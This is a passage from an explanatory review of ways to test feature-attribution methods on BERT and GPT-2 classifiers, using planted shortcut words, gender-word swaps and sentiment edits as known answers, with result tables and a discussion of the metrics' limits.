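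| Model | Training | Accuracy, all gendered words | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | None for this task | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT-C | New output layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT-CE | New output layer, word vectors relearned from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | New output layer, word vectors trained further | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT-CEfAf | New output layer, word vectors and attention layers trained further | 99.7% | 98.8% |
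| OLA-CEA | One-layer model trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The metric, mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that goes to the words in the answer key. After scaling the scores $s_j$ to be non-negative and add up to 1, it is

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \sum_j s_j h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is 1 for a word in the key and 0 otherwise. If the key has two words and a method gives them 0.9 and 0, mass accuracy is 0.9. The omission costs nothing, which is deliberate. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, explain that a model may use only some of the informative features, and an explanation that lists only those is just as correct.

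Integrated gradients did best on the BERT models, and LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, were also among the top methods. Most methods scored below 0.25 when only the subject's words changed, but often scored above it when all gendered words changed. Part of this difference arises because the second key contains more words. If all seven words of the example had equal scores, the result would be 2/7 (0.29) with the subject's words as the key and 3/7 (0.43) with all the gendered words. Nearly all methods did better on the one-layer model, where gradient times input did best.

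No method beat a baseline that scores each word by the covariance between its TF-IDF value and the label. This baseline doesn't use the model, so its scores are the same for every model. Its success shows that GECOBench tests whether the highlighted words are associated with the label, not whether the model used them. Wilming and colleagues chose this criterion deliberately, partly because a faithful explanation can highlight suppressor variables, which help a model predict the label but aren't themselves associated with it.

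The criterion would give wrong answers for Bastings and colleagues' two-token shortcuts. In an ordered pair, both tokens appear in every text of both classes, so neither alone is associated with the label, but their order determines it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such interactions.

Mass accuracy also helps explain why integrated gradients did best in this test while gradient length did best in the other. Suppose a ten-word text has one word in the key, with a saliency of 3, and the other nine words each have a saliency of 1. The ranking is perfect, but mass accuracy is only 3/12, or 0.25, because the other nine words hold most of the total saliency.

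Wilming and colleagues think that gender bias from BERT's original training lowers the scores. A biased model might, for example, treat "kitchen" as a female word. In support of this, the models in which only the word vectors and output layer had been relearned or adjusted scored higher than BERT-C when all gendered words changed. But they also scored higher than BERT-CEfAf, in which more of the network had been adjusted, so more training did not always help. The one-layer model has no earlier training, but it is also much shallower than BERT, and either difference could explain its better scores.

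### Adding a sentiment word

Another way to test scores is to edit a sentence and check whether the scores reflect the edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied this test to features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than to words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal values as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from these features and scored each feature by its importance to the classifier.

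Each edit either added "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. The features whose values changed count as the correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). It also gives the correlation between each feature's score and how much of the edit's effect on GPT-2 disappeared when the researchers switched that feature off.

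| Scores | Word added: AUROC | Word added: correlation | Word deleted: AUROC | Word deleted: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Average over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.458 | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Classifier's weights | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.503 | −0.099 |

The averages are the same for SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, because the classifier is linear.

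Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that the methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence, and suggest this is because a deletion changes many features by small amounts. But the position of the edit may also matter. They read the features at the last token, and the added word always comes at the end, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. Adding a neutral word at the end, or inserting the sentiment word earlier, would help separate these explanations.

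A known edit also doesn't always have the expected effect. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions.

### Weaker shortcuts

Most planted words are unusually easy to learn and to find. Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts appear in a sixth of the training texts and always predict the correct label. A real shortcut, such as an actor's name, might appear in a few reviews out of a thousand and sometimes predict the wrong label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that deep networks can prefer a less predictive feature if it is more available, for instance because it is repeated or has larger values. An invented token that always predicts the correct label is an extreme case of an easily learned feature.

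In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted rare shortcuts by inserting actors' names into IMDB reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the actor associated with the opposite label to a test review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified all such test reviews. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points.

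With such shortcuts, the name should get some credit in each text, but nobody knows how much. At 0.3%, the model still correctly classified 54% of the positive reviews that contained the "bad" actor, so the rest of the review must still have affected its predictions.

Eshuijs and colleagues instead tested whether a method gives the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the two kinds of names better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution selects the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that push most strongly towards a label, and divides each head's contribution among the tokens it draws on. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. They designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names, so the comparison favours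 it. The test also compares names only with other names, so a planted name could outscore the random one and still fall outside the review's top five words.

### From the altered model to the original

The known answer applies only to the model trained on the planted words. A developer can use the protocol to choose a method for explaining an existing classifier, but then has to assume that the method works equally well on that classifier. This is more reasonable than relying on results from another architecture, because the two models share a design and most of their training data. But the original model may rely on dozens of weak cues, and a method's success at finding one dominant token is weak evidence that it can rank those cues correctly.

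Bastings and colleagues also report results from a single training run for each model, so small differences between methods may not persist after retraining, but large failures are more informative. For BERT and the ordered pairs in SST-2, integrated gradients with a padding reference had a precision of only 10–14%, even though the planted tokens alone determined the label. A developer who suspects that a similar BERT classifier relies on phrases like "3 out of 10" has good reason to avoid integrated gradients with that reference.
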